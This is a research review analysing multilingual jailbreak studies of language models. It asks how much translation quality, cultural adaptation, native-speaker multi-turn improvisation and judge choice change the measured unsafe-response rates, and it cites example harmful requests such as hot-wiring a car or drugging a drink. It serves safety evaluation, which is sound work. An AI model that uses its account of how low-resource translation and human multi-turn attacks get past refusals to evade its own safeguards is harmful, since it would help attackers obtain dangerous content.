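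In a third study, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) checked whether their results held when they removed doubtful LLM translations. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address, and recorded how often the models chose to open the page. Two small GPT-5-series models translated the requests into six other languages, and two other OpenAI models rated between 86.5% and 100% of the translations as adequate, depending on the language and the judge. The tested models chose to open the page for 46.9% of the English requests and an average of 67.4% of those in the other languages.

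The models opened the page 27.5 points more often in Igbo than in English. The difference fell to 23.3 points when only translations that passed the strictest available check were included. Weak translations might therefore account for about four points, or 15% of the gap, but some of the reduction could come from the filter changing which requests are in the sample. One of the judges, GPT-4.1, was also among the ten models tested, and a filter based on its judgments could favor requests that it easily recognizes as harmful.

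The same filter made little difference to the answers models gave after opening a page. For each group of models, it shifted the gap between English and Igbo or Swahili in the share of harmful answers by at most 2.5 points. Nawal and colleagues also include a control with an alternative translator, which makes their study the closest so far to a direct comparison. But their main measure is whether a model opens a page, and a model that does so can still refuse to help.

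### What the missing study would take

Directly comparing LLM and human translations would be cheap. MultiJail already provides the human translations, and Al Sahili and colleagues paid about $4.20 per 1,000 items for GPT-5-mini, so producing LLM versions of all 2,835 translations would cost about $12 at that price. Adding versions from a machine translation engine would allow a three-way comparison. Generating and judging the target models' responses would cost extra. This number of pairs could probably detect an average translator effect of about two points, but not one point, as with the comparison of native speakers and Google Translate.

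The researchers should report the LLM's refusals separately, then compare unsafe rates on the prompts that all three translators completed. They should also add some new source prompts, because an LLM may have been trained on MultiJail's published translations. It might then reproduce a native speaker's wording, which would make the LLM and the human translator look more alike than they are.

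## When native speakers rewrite the prompts and carry on the conversation

The studies so far changed who translated a request but kept the request itself the same. Native speakers can also adapt a prompt to their own country by changing the places, institutions and laws in it, or carry on the conversation by writing each new message in response to the model's last reply. Either method can move the unsafe rate by ten points or more, compared with about one point for the choice of translator in MultiJail. These larger differences are not translator effects, because the model no longer receives the same request.

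Marx and Dunaiski, at Stellenbosch University, compared scripted and improvised conversations in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa, isiZulu and English. The scripted conversations, using Google Translate for any translation, led to unsafe content 59.84% of the time, compared with 75.82% when native speakers corrected the first prompt and then continued freely. In their abstract, they call translation quality "the critical factor determining jailbreak success" in low-resource languages. But the rate in English, which needed no translation, also rose, by 15.32 points.

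### Single prompts and the quality filter

The researchers began with single prompts, putting MultiJail's English prompts through Google Translate and sending the results to seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Only DeepSeek's unsafe rate exceeded 10%, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. A quality filter had left only 47 prompts, so these rates correspond to about eight and six replies.

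To pass the filter, a translation had to score at least one standard deviation above its language's average on all three back-translation measures. About 15% of the MultiJail prompts and 55 of the longer conversations passed, so the results reflect only Google Translate's best-scoring translations.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translating a single prompt no longer gets past safety training. They contrast their results with an 83.49% unsafe rate for Kiswahili in the 2023 MultiJail study by Deng and colleagues. In that study's detailed results, the figure is GPT-3.5-turbo's rate when a separate jailbreak instruction accompanied the Kiswahili prompts. Without the instruction, the rate was 7.94%. Plain translation into Kiswahili rarely worked in 2023 either, so the comparison is not evidence that models have improved.

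### What changed when people took over

The longer conversations came from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced testers wrote them in English, and the set includes only conversations that had already succeeded against some model. High unsafe rates are unsurprising for such a set and can't be compared directly with the rates for single MultiJail prompts.

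In the automated version, software sent the translated messages in order whatever the model replied, so a follow-up written for one model's answer could make little sense after a different answer. In the human version, a native speaker corrected Google's translation of the first message, sent it, and then wrote the rest. The native speakers had the first five English messages for reference and could send up to ten in all. They stopped when the model produced something harmful, and they judged the outcome themselves.

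Three people took part for each language except Kiswahili, which had one. The table gives the average unsafe rates and the lowest and highest rates among participants.

| Language | Automated | People | Range among people | Rise | Rise minus English rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | 79.49% to 93.75% | 15.32 points | |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | 86.67% to 91.03% | 20.04 points | +4.7 points |
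| Kiswahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | One person | 0.99 points | −14.3 points |
| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | 29.17% to 78.79% | 12.65 points | −2.7 points |
| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | 36.67% to 74.07% | 12.31 points | −3.0 points |

The last column subtracts the English rise from each language's rise. If better translation had added to the effect of having a person in the conversation, rates in the African languages should have risen more than the rate in English. Only the Afrikaans rate did, and Afrikaans was the language Google Translate already handled best. The average rise across the four African languages was 11.5 points, less than in English.

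The gaps between languages also suggest that poor translation wasn't the cause, since they grew when native speakers replaced Google Translate, when they should have shrunk. With Google Translate, isiXhosa was 27 points below English and isiZulu was 24 points below. With native speakers, the gaps were 30 and 26 points.

Comparing gains in percentage points may be unfair, because a language that starts at 73% has less room to rise than one that starts at 46%. Adjusting for this weakens the case for translation. People working in English eliminated 56% of the automated method's failures, compared with 23% in isiXhosa and 25% in isiZulu.

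The subtraction also assumes that improvising would help equally in every language if translation were perfect. But the English participants may have been more skilled, or the models easier to steer in English, and either could hide a true benefit from better translation.

The estimates are also very imprecise. If we treat each participant's rate as one observation, the standard error is about 12 points for the isiXhosa estimate of −3.0 and about 17 points for the isiZulu estimate of −2.7. The data are consistent with better translation raising or lowering either rate by ten points.

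Results depended heavily on the person. Two isiZulu speakers differed by nearly 50 points, and the least successful participants in isiZulu and isiXhosa did worse than the automated script. Marx and Dunaiski acknowledge that conversational strategy and skill matter as well as translation. In tests entirely in English, Li and colleagues had already found that people outperformed six automated attacks combined by 20 to 65 points on three protected models. They urge caution in comparing human and automated rates because the setups differed, and the same caution applies here.

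### Which models and conversations are in the averages

The automated averages cover seven target models, but people talked only to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. All five automated rates in the table match whole numbers out of 385, which is seven models times 55 conversations. The English rate of 72.73%, for instance, is 280 out of 385.

This mismatch could account for a few points. Leaving out only the lowest-scoring model in each language, which was never one of the three that people used, raises the automated averages by 1.6 to 4.5 points. But people didn't use DeepSeek or GPT-4o-mini either, and leaving out those two, which were among the highest-scoring models, would lower the averages again. The researchers have the automated results for each model, so they could make the comparison with the same three.

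The conversations differed too. A breakdown by model lists only 13 starting prompts in English, 26 in Afrikaans, 10 in Kiswahili, 9 in isiXhosa and 11 in isiZulu, each used with three models. These rows appear to cover one participant per language. The isiXhosa and isiZulu rows match the highest individual rates exactly, and the English row matches the lowest.

That would explain why the totals disagree. The abstract gives the human unsafe rate as 75.8%, but the conclusion gives 77.08%, which is the average of the five rows in this breakdown. The conclusion also reports gains of 28.6 points in isiXhosa and 30.6 in isiZulu, more than twice those in the main results. Comparing only the best participant in each language with the automated rate gives similar gains of 28.4 and 29.7 points.

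Even the 75.82% is higher than the plain average of the five human rates, 72.1%, probably because it gives more weight to languages with more conversations, such as Afrikaans. If every language counts equally, the overall rise is 12.3 points instead of 16.

### Could four languages show that translation quality matters?

As further evidence, Marx and Dunaiski report correlations of 0.87, 0.91 and 0.92 between three measures of translation quality and the automated unsafe rate. They don't state the number of data points, but it is probably four, one for each language. Individual conversations have yes-or-no outcomes, which almost never correlate so closely with a quality score. Using all seven models in each language would give 28 data points, but the models' unsafe rates differed by up to 36 percentage points within a single language, which is too much scatter for a correlation of 0.9.

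Recalculating from the published language averages gives 0.94, 0.87 and 0.87, similar but not identical. With four data points, a correlation must reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Any other property, including how well the target models understand the languages, would also correlate strongly if it ranked the four languages in roughly the same order.

The quality filter is another reason for doubt. To pass, an isiXhosa translation had to score at least 0.60 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and a Kiswahili translation at least 0.64. The thresholds were similar, but the automated unsafe rate was 17 points lower in isiXhosa than in Kiswahili.

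The researchers' best evidence is that isiXhosa and isiZulu also drew more unrelated and garbled replies, but a model that is weak in the language could produce those too. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell these causes apart in *TukaBench*. They machine-translated 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench into seven African languages, and two translators per language corrected the output. A judge then separated refusals and harmful answers from deflections, which are replies that missed the point of the request.

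Across the eight models they tested in isiXhosa, deflections averaged 15% of responses, compared with 4% in Kiswahili and 2% in English, so correcting the translations evidently didn't remove the problem. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) used native speakers as judges in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* and found something similar in Yoruba. Some models refused almost no prompts but gave few harmful answers, because they hadn't understood the requests.

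To separate the effect of translation from that of improvisation, native speakers could translate all the messages in the 55 conversations, about 300 per language, without changing the requests. Software would then send these translations to the same seven models in the same order as the Google Translate versions. Any difference in the unsafe rate would come from the translator. A second group could improvise in English through Google Translate, which would show how much a person can achieve without a native speaker's wording.

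### Adapting the request to a culture

Adaptation falls between translation and improvisation. The prompt stays fixed during the test, but its details are changed to suit the place where the language is spoken. In *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) compared direct translations with adapted versions in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. They used 500 pairs of prompts per language, with both prompts in a pair based on the same English request. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions, drawing on local news, legal information and online discussions for the adapted ones, which local experts then reviewed.

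The unsafe rate was higher for adapted prompts in all 16 combinations of language and target model, by 9.3 points on average.

| Language | Direct translation | Adapted version | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | 9.1 points |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | 7.9 points |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | 11.8 points |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | 8.5 points |

The 16 results aren't independent, since all four models received the same prompts in each language. The smallest rises, 2.6 and 2.8 points, could be due to chance, but an average rise this large across 2,000 pairs is unlikely to be. The rate rose in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and harm category. The largest fall was 15.5 points, for misinformation in Korean.

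Choi and colleagues attribute the difference solely to cultural context, but the adapted prompts also scored higher on plausibility and on how directly they asked for the intended kind of harm. The gap was especially wide for Japanese prompts meant to elicit toxic language, where the translations averaged 0.56 out of 5 for matching the category and the adapted versions averaged 4.25. We would expect a low unsafe rate from translated prompts that barely ask for toxic language.

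That probably isn't the whole explanation. Japanese had the largest overall improvement on this score but the smallest rise in the unsafe rate, while Thai had the smallest improvement and the largest rise. The cultural depth score doesn't predict the rises any better, since Khmer gained most on it and Thai again gained least.

The study has no English comparison, so it can't show whether local detail matters more in the local language. *TukaBench* can help because it includes English results. Akinode and colleagues also rewrote the 100 JailbreakBench prompts in English to fit African settings, then translated the adapted versions. They tested both the original and the adapted prompts in English as well. The table gives the average unsafe rates for the nine models in their main results.

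| Language | Original request | Adapted request | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 17.0% | 11.2 points |
| Kiswahili | 8.6% | 17.6% | 9.0 points |
| Amharic | 11.0% | 17.6% | 6.6 points |
| Hausa | 13.9% | 18.8% | 4.9 points |
| Igbo | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 points |
| Chichewa | 18.0% | 21.6% | 3.6 points |
| Yoruba | 22.4% | 25.4% | 3.0 points |

The isiXhosa rate, based on eight of the nine models, rose by about 5 points, and the English rate rose the most. As in the Stellenbosch study, an apparent benefit of native-language work also appeared where there was no translation, in this case in English.

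The English prompts contained African names and institutions, so unfamiliar local content could still explain the rise. But the adapted requests were also more detailed, and Akinode and colleagues warn that they aren't directly equivalent to the originals. Adding American detail to the original English prompts would show how much of the rise comes from detail of any kind.

### Changing only the local name

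In October 2026, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag reported a much narrower form of adaptation in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Their software removes the harmful terms from an English request and translates the harmless-looking template that remains. It then fills the gaps with generic harmful terms to make the translated version. For the localized version, it instead inserts a local reference, such as a group or an event, and may rephrase the sentence around it.

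Localized prompts usually produced lower unsafe rates. Across 58 languages, localized versions of HarmBench prompts significantly lowered the rate for five of seven leading open models. The largest fall was 7.2 points, for the Swiss model Apertus-70B, while the rate for the smaller Apertus-8B rose by 2.3 points. Six of the seven models also had lower rates with localized prompts from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset.

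These falls may partly reflect which requests could be localized. The software accepted a local reference only where it fitted, so there are far fewer localized prompts than translated ones. The translated averages seem to include requests that have no localized version. A follow-up test avoids this problem by using the same requests in the same 12 languages.

| Version of the prompt | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
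|---|---|---|
| Generic term | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local reference, wording otherwise unchanged | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Local reference, sentence rephrased | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Here the local reference alone raised one model's rate by 1.9 points and lowered the other's by 0.7. Rephrasing added about one point for both. These effects are far smaller than the 9.3 points in Choi and colleagues' study, perhaps because their adapted prompts could change much more of the request. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so the target models don't fully explain the gap. With Choi and colleagues' adapted prompts, that model's unsafe rate rose by 2.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the language, but with the localized HarmBench prompts it fell from 15.8% to 13.1%. The requests, languages and judges also differed, so the method of adaptation may not be the only reason.

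Rewording a prompt can change the unsafe rate even when it adds no local content. Neuwinger and colleagues made two paraphrases of each translated template. For the WildGuardMix requests, the paraphrases had higher unsafe rates than the main translation in all seven models, by up to 3.7 points. The HarmBench requests, which are shorter and more direct, showed no such pattern. A native speaker asked to correct a machine translation may also rephrase it, so part of a measured translator effect could come from rewording unrelated to accuracy.

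The generic and local versions also often produced unsafe answers to different requests, even though their overall unsafe rates were similar. Of the requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one version, fewer than half got one in both. Of those that got an unsafe answer in only one version, about 45% did so in the local one. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that translation alone can't reveal these local-only failures.

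Even replacing one generic term with another changed many verdicts. In the WildGuardMix test, between 60% and 92% of each model's unsafe answers came from templates that produced unsafe answers with some generic terms and safe answers with others. A second set of generic terms might therefore have exposed many of the failures found with local references. Comparing two generic sets would show how much overlap to expect when culture plays no part.

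## How much translation quality explains, prompt by prompt

Marx and Dunaiski used averages for four languages to argue that translation quality is critical. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on individual prompts. They sent all 315 MultiJail prompts, in English and in nine translations by native speakers, to 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times. GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million responses.

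Better translations got slightly safer responses. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how far a prompt's results in another language differed from those predicted from its English results. Some of the largest differences still came from serious translation errors.

### Item response theory

A student who scores 70% on an easy exam may know less than one who scores 60% on a hard exam. Exam designers have for decades used item response theory to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together from all the answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to safety tests, treating language models as the students and prompts as the questions.

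In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at 0, 88% at 2 and 12% at −2, so a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues treat a safe response as a correct answer and add terms for language:

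P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | Meaning | Differs between |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safely a configuration responds in general | Configurations |
| δ | How much safer or less safe it is in a given language | Configurations and languages |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Prompts |
| γ | How much harder prompts in general are in a given language | Languages |
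| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict | Prompts and languages |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones | Prompts |

The researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero in English, so they measure every other language against it.

Suppose α = 1, θ + δ = 2, β = −1 and γ = 0.3. If τ is 0, the number in brackets is 2 − (−1 + 0.3) = 2.7. The chance of a safe response is then 93.7%, and the chance of an unsafe one is about 6%. If τ is 2, the number in brackets falls to 0.7 and the chance of an unsafe response rises to about 33%.

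The same τ can have a very different effect on another prompt. The next table adds a column for α = 2.72, the average in MultiJail, and leaves the rest of the example unchanged.

| τ | Chance of an unsafe response, α = 1 | Chance of an unsafe response, α = 2.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 33.2% | 13.0% |
| 4 | 78.6% | 97.2% |

The formula alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili τ would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that most prompts have a τ near zero. They also chose 40 anchor prompts, whose behavior changed least between languages, to fix the scale.

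Because τ picks up only what sets one prompt apart from the others in the same language, it would hardly change if a translator made every Swahili prompt equally clumsy. That effect would go into γ.

A widespread translation problem could also make the choice of anchors less reliable. In a simulation where half the prompts had become harder by the same amount, 60% of the chosen anchors had shifted, worse than the 50% expected by chance. When the shifts went in both directions, as in the real estimates, 27% of the chosen anchors had shifted.

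The formula also gives each configuration a single θ, which makes sense only if safety is mostly one trait. Zhang and colleagues found that one factor explained 73% of the variance in MultiJail results when they combined ten runs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) for eight safety benchmarks. The findings are compatible because MultiJail mainly tests refusal.

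A more doubtful simplification is that each prompt has the same α in all ten languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted similar formulas to 102 language models' answers to translated math problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between 11 languages was 0.53 for the problems' difficulty but only 0.19 for the equivalent of α. If α also varies by language in MultiJail, some of that variation will end up in τ and could hide part of τ's relationship with translation quality.

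### How quality relates to safety

Three native speakers, one each for Bengali, Chinese and Thai, rated 315 translations apiece from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a fluent translation that fully kept the meaning and tone, and a 2 meant errors that changed or obscured the meaning. Raters were told to choose the lower score when unsure. For all nine languages, Zhang and colleagues also used automatic measures, namely LaBSE, which compares the meaning of two texts, and three COMET models, which estimate translation quality.

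The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The researchers repeated the analysis on XSafety with one response per prompt, and the table includes those results.

| Prompts and quality scores | Correlation with safe responses | Correlation with τ |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, automatic scores | 0.11 to 0.21 | about −0.10 |
| MultiJail, native speakers' ratings | 0.05 | −0.01 |
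| XSafety, automatic scores | 0.22 | −0.02 |

Better translations thus tended to draw slightly more safe responses and have slightly lower τ. This is consistent with the comparison of M2M100 and Google Translate, where the translations that were probably worse drew more unsafe responses.

The 1% figure is the square of the correlation, −0.10. By the same calculation, translation quality accounts for about 1% to 4% of the variation in MultiJail's safe-response rates with quality measured by the automatic scores, and 0.3% with quality measured by the native speakers' ratings.

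These shares may be too low, because the automatic scores are poor measures of quality. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. If the scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality and their errors were unrelated to safety, the true correlation with τ would be −0.20, and quality would explain 4% of the variance. The native speakers' ratings show no sign of a larger effect, but they have errors too, and only one person rated each language.

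The share also depends on how many translations are poor. In MultiJail, 839 of the 945 rated translations scored 4 or 5, and only 40 scored 1 or 2. If a fraction p of the translations are poor, the variance due to the difference between poor and good ones is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.04 when 4% are poor and 0.25 when half are. The same average effect would therefore produce about six times as much variance if half the translations were poor, as might happen with a weak translation engine.

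### Six mistranslations

Zhang and colleagues then looked at the 50 translations with the most extreme τ among those the native speakers had rated. Six had scored 1 or 2 for quality, compared with about two expected by chance. The native speakers explained what had gone wrong in each of the six.

| Language | Change in meaning | τ | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Hot-wiring a car became warming it | 8.2 | 57% |
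| Bengali | Illegal drugs became medicine | 5.2 | 30% |
| Chinese | Hot-wiring a car became less clearly criminal | 2.4 | 12% |
| Chinese | Drugging a drink became secretly drinking it | 1.8 | 9% |
| Bengali | Drugging a drink became drinking it | 1.7 | 6% |
| Bengali | A nuclear attack became letting a country build nuclear weapons | 1.3 | 31% |

If the translations were independent, six or more would turn up by chance about 2% of the time. But they come from only four source prompts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

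All four source prompts contain English slang or a word with more than one meaning. A native Bengali speaker can write perfect Bengali and still not know what "hot-wire" means, so using human translators doesn't rule out mistranslations of such words.

These six prompts show that translation quality can matter a great deal for a few prompts even when it matters little on average. The 40 poor translations have an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones. Their τ values add up to about 23.3, and the six prompts contribute 20.6 of that. The other 34 average about 0.08, slightly less than the good translations. Nearly all of the apparent effect of poor quality on τ therefore comes from six of the 945 items.

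A few very high τ values have little effect on a rank correlation across 945 rated translations. If the Bengali hot-wiring prompt's τ were 6 instead of 8.2, for example, it would only drop from first place to second.

These six prompts also have little effect on the unsafe rates that most studies report. Even if accurate translations drew no unsafe responses, correcting the four Bengali prompts would lower the Bengali unsafe rate by only 0.4 percentage points, and correcting the two Chinese prompts would lower the Chinese rate by less than 0.1. But a company that ranked Bengali requests by how much they need extra safety training would find a question about warming up a car near the top of its list.

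Dhar and colleagues found a similar pattern in math problems, where changes in difficulty between languages came from particular problems rather than whole languages. Some problems kept almost the same difficulty rank in all 11 languages, while the ranks of others varied with a standard deviation of up to 92 places in a list of 250.

### One prompt in eight languages

Mistranslation may not fully explain even the worst outlier, the hot-wiring prompt. Its τ is above 5 in seven languages and 2.4 in Chinese. In Thai its τ is 7.9, nearly as high as in Bengali, yet the Thai version is not among the six severe mistranslations.

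The English prompt may be the unusual one. Because τ compares each translation with the English, a request that models refuse exceptionally reliably in English will have a high τ in many languages, even where the translation is good. For example, a translation may use an ordinary phrase for starting a car without a key, which may sound less criminal than "hot-wire".

Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference. On average, two of the resulting lists of the 100 highest τ values shared about 55 entries. The lists must differ somewhat because a reference language can't appear on its own list, but many of the outliers evidently depend on which language is the reference.

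The hot-wiring prompt also distorts a broader result. Zhang and colleagues report that the highest τ values cluster in physical crimes, with theft first. Theft accounts for 18 of the top 100, with an average τ of 4.0. Eight of those 18 are versions of the hot-wiring prompt. Without them, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, and it drops from first to 14th of 17 categories.

The researchers could measure how much the mistranslations matter by having bilingual speakers correct the six prompts and sending the new versions to the same models. If τ stayed high, the cause would have to be something else, such as the English wording or cultural differences.

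The native speakers found cultural or conceptual gaps in 12 of 30 prompts with extreme τ and perfect translations. Some of the 12 mentioned the FBI or Social Security numbers, for instance. But nobody reviewed a comparison group of prompts with ordinary τ, where American references may be just as common.

### When English is the least safe language

English had the highest unsafe rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations, compared with about six if every language were equally likely to have the highest rate. We would have expected safety training to work best in English, where most of the training examples are.

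The 22 configurations are all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Several configurations of one model are hardly independent evidence, but the proportion is similar when each model counts once (6 of 16). The size of the effect varies much more. Grok models without step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe responses to 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3%, so its English rate can't be many points above its rates in other languages.

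A model may also look safer in another language because it doesn't understand the prompts. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) attributes small models' low unsafe rates in languages such as Swahili to the models' inability to write coherent text. Anyanwu and colleagues therefore report both the unsafe rate and a comprehension rate, which is the share of prompts a model understood.

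Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for Grok responses that showed a failure to understand the language. The corrected rates exclude those responses, as well as requests that the provider's system blocked.

| Language | Unsafe rate | Responses showing incomprehension | Corrected unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
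| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

The check was lenient because its instructions had GPT-4.1-mini accept any response that engaged with the content, so a fluent answer to a misunderstood request could pass. Nawal and colleagues used a finer classification in their own study, with a separate category for responses that did not give a usable answer. Still, the check would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Incomprehension could explain the whole gap only if Grok had misunderstood between 31% and 45% of the prompts, depending on the language, and given a safe response each time. The DeepSeek and Claude configurations did not get the same check.

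Poor translation is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues argue that unusual wording in translated prompts should make the other languages less safe, which is the opposite of what they found. But translation can also remove the harm from a request and lower the unsafe rate. This seems unlikely to fully explain Grok's results. About 11% of the rated translations had notable problems. If all of those had become harmless, and the prompts were otherwise typical, a 22% unsafe rate would fall by 2.4 points, while the corrected gaps are between 6 and 10 points. Given the same translations, GPT models were also often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

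The reversal also appeared on XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations. Zhang and colleagues describe both datasets as written in English, but most of XSafety's English prompts are translations from Chinese. This makes translated wording in the other languages less likely to be the only reason English comes out worst.

Other studies give mixed support. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models on 200 plain HarmBench requests in ten languages. Claude Sonnet 4's unsafe rate was highest in English and Swahili, at 6.0%, and lowest in Bengali, at 1.5%, a difference of nine responses. On a second set of prompts, its rate was below 2% in every language and highest in Swahili. English was the safest language on HarmBench for three of the four open models.

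Marx and Dunaiski found the lowest unsafe rate in English for all seven models they tested, including one from xAI. But they used only 47 MultiJail prompts, and the differences between languages weren't significant for any single model.

### One set of human translations

MultiJail's human translations varied in quality, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare them with translations of the same prompts by another kind of translator. We therefore can't infer from the 1% figure how much the unsafe rate would change if Google Translate or an LLM replaced the native speakers.

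Even the comparison of good and poor human translations uses different prompts for each group. Prompts with slang are harder to translate, and models may treat them differently regardless of translation quality. Comparing two translations of the same prompt would remove this problem.

Researchers could make such a comparison with little change to the item response model by entering the native speakers' Bengali and Google's Bengali as if they were two languages. The difference between the two values of γ would estimate the average translator effect, on the model's scale instead of in percentage points. For each prompt, the difference between the two values of τ would show whether switching translators had affected that prompt more than the others. The anchors would have to be prompts that bilingual readers had judged equivalent in both versions, because selecting them statistically can fail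 when a translator shifts many prompts in the same direction.

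## How scoring can create or hide a translator effect

Zhang and colleagues' item response model and all the comparisons of translators so far depend on the judge's labels being correct. The judge can affect the unsafe rate far more than the translator does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the scoring method changed the unsafe rate for the same translated prompts by more than 90 percentage points, while the human and machine translations in earlier sections differed by only about one to five points.

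### Three ways to score the same cases

The study took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and translated them into four low-resource languages with googletrans, a software library that uses Google Translate. The target models were Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, which makes 150 combinations of request and model. Each combination produced four responses, one per language, and the researchers translated these back into English. They then scored them in three ways:

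- Keyword matching counts a success if any of the four responses contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals.
- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, rates the risk of one response, which a separate model selects from the four.
- Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, follows the rubric from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. It rates how specific and convincing each response is, and the best of the four counts. A response with no relevant or useful content gets a zero, just like a refusal.

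The researchers also scored one response to each original English request. The table combines the three target models.

| Scoring method | English requests | Translated requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 12.7% | 96.0% | +83.3 points |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 1.3% | 62.7% | +61.3 points |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 8.0% | 2.7% | −5.3 points |

The first two methods suggest that translation made the models much less safe. With the rubric, the models look slightly safer after translation, even though each translated request had four chances to succeed and each English request had one. All 12 of the rubric's English successes came from Vicuna, which had only three after translation. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance at most about 4% of the time.

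Having four chances inflates the 96.0%. If the four responses were independent, each would need only a 55% chance of avoiding the refusal phrases to produce that figure. By the same calculation, the rubric's rate is below 1% per response, so the two methods would still be more than 50 points apart with a single translation.

The rubric's passing mark of 0.5 doesn't explain the low rate either. Translated requests scored about 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so at most about ten of the 150 cases could have scored above zero.

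The 2.7% rate is still unverified, because nobody compared Qwen3-30B's labels with human labels for these responses, and the tests that validated the original StrongREJECT judge used other models. The closest thing to a check is a separate experiment in which Llama 2 answered each English request 100 times. An informal manual review found at least one success for about 42% of the requests, compared with 50% for the rubric and 100% for keyword matching.

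### Responses that only translate the request

The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those 40 were translations. Keyword matching counted a success for all 50 requests.

The researchers think the model probably treated the task as translation. A poor translation could encourage this by losing the verb that makes a sentence an instruction, because a model given a foreign sentence with no instruction can do little except translate or explain it. In their published example, the English prompt was a request to write a letter, but the response only described one and muddled its purpose. The instruction may have been lost in Google's translation or in Vicuna's.

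A model with a weak command of the language might respond the same way to a perfect translation. To test this, native speakers could translate the same 50 requests. If Vicuna translated far fewer of their versions back into English, Google's wording would be largely to blame. Keyword matching counts both back-translations and harmful answers as successes, so it would not show the difference if Vicuna gave harmful answers instead. If Vicuna refused instead, keyword matching would show a large translator effect even though neither set of translations had produced harmful help.

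The rubric avoids these errors but gives both refusals and failures to understand a score of zero. Nawal and colleagues used a language model to classify the non-harmful answers that four small open models gave after opening a web page. Refusals made up 70% of these answers for English requests but only 27% for Igbo requests, while failures to provide a usable answer rose from 24% to 71%. Two translators could therefore get the same low score from a strict judge, one because the target model refused its prompts and the other because the model couldn't understand them.

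### The Scots Gaelic result

The dispute over scoring translated prompts goes back to a 2023 study by Yong and colleagues, which tested GPT-4 on prompts translated with Google Translate. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the 520 AdvBench requests in English but 43% in Scots Gaelic. It engaged with 79% of the requests in at least one of four low-resource languages.

People labeled these responses, and they counted a response that only identified the language or translated the request as unclear, not as a success. In Guarani, GPT-4 engaged with 16% of the requests and refused 18%, and the other 66% of responses were unclear. Counting every response that wasn't a refusal as a success would have raised the rate to 82% in Guarani and 55% in Scots Gaelic, putting Guarani above Scots Gaelic instead of below it.

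However, the label for success required only that GPT-4 engage with the request on topic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, questioned whether such responses were useful to an attacker. The original study had published one Scots Gaelic example, a request for weapon-making instructions, with only the beginning of GPT-4's response. When they sent the request to GPT-4 again, all three new responses began similarly, but none went on to give useful information.

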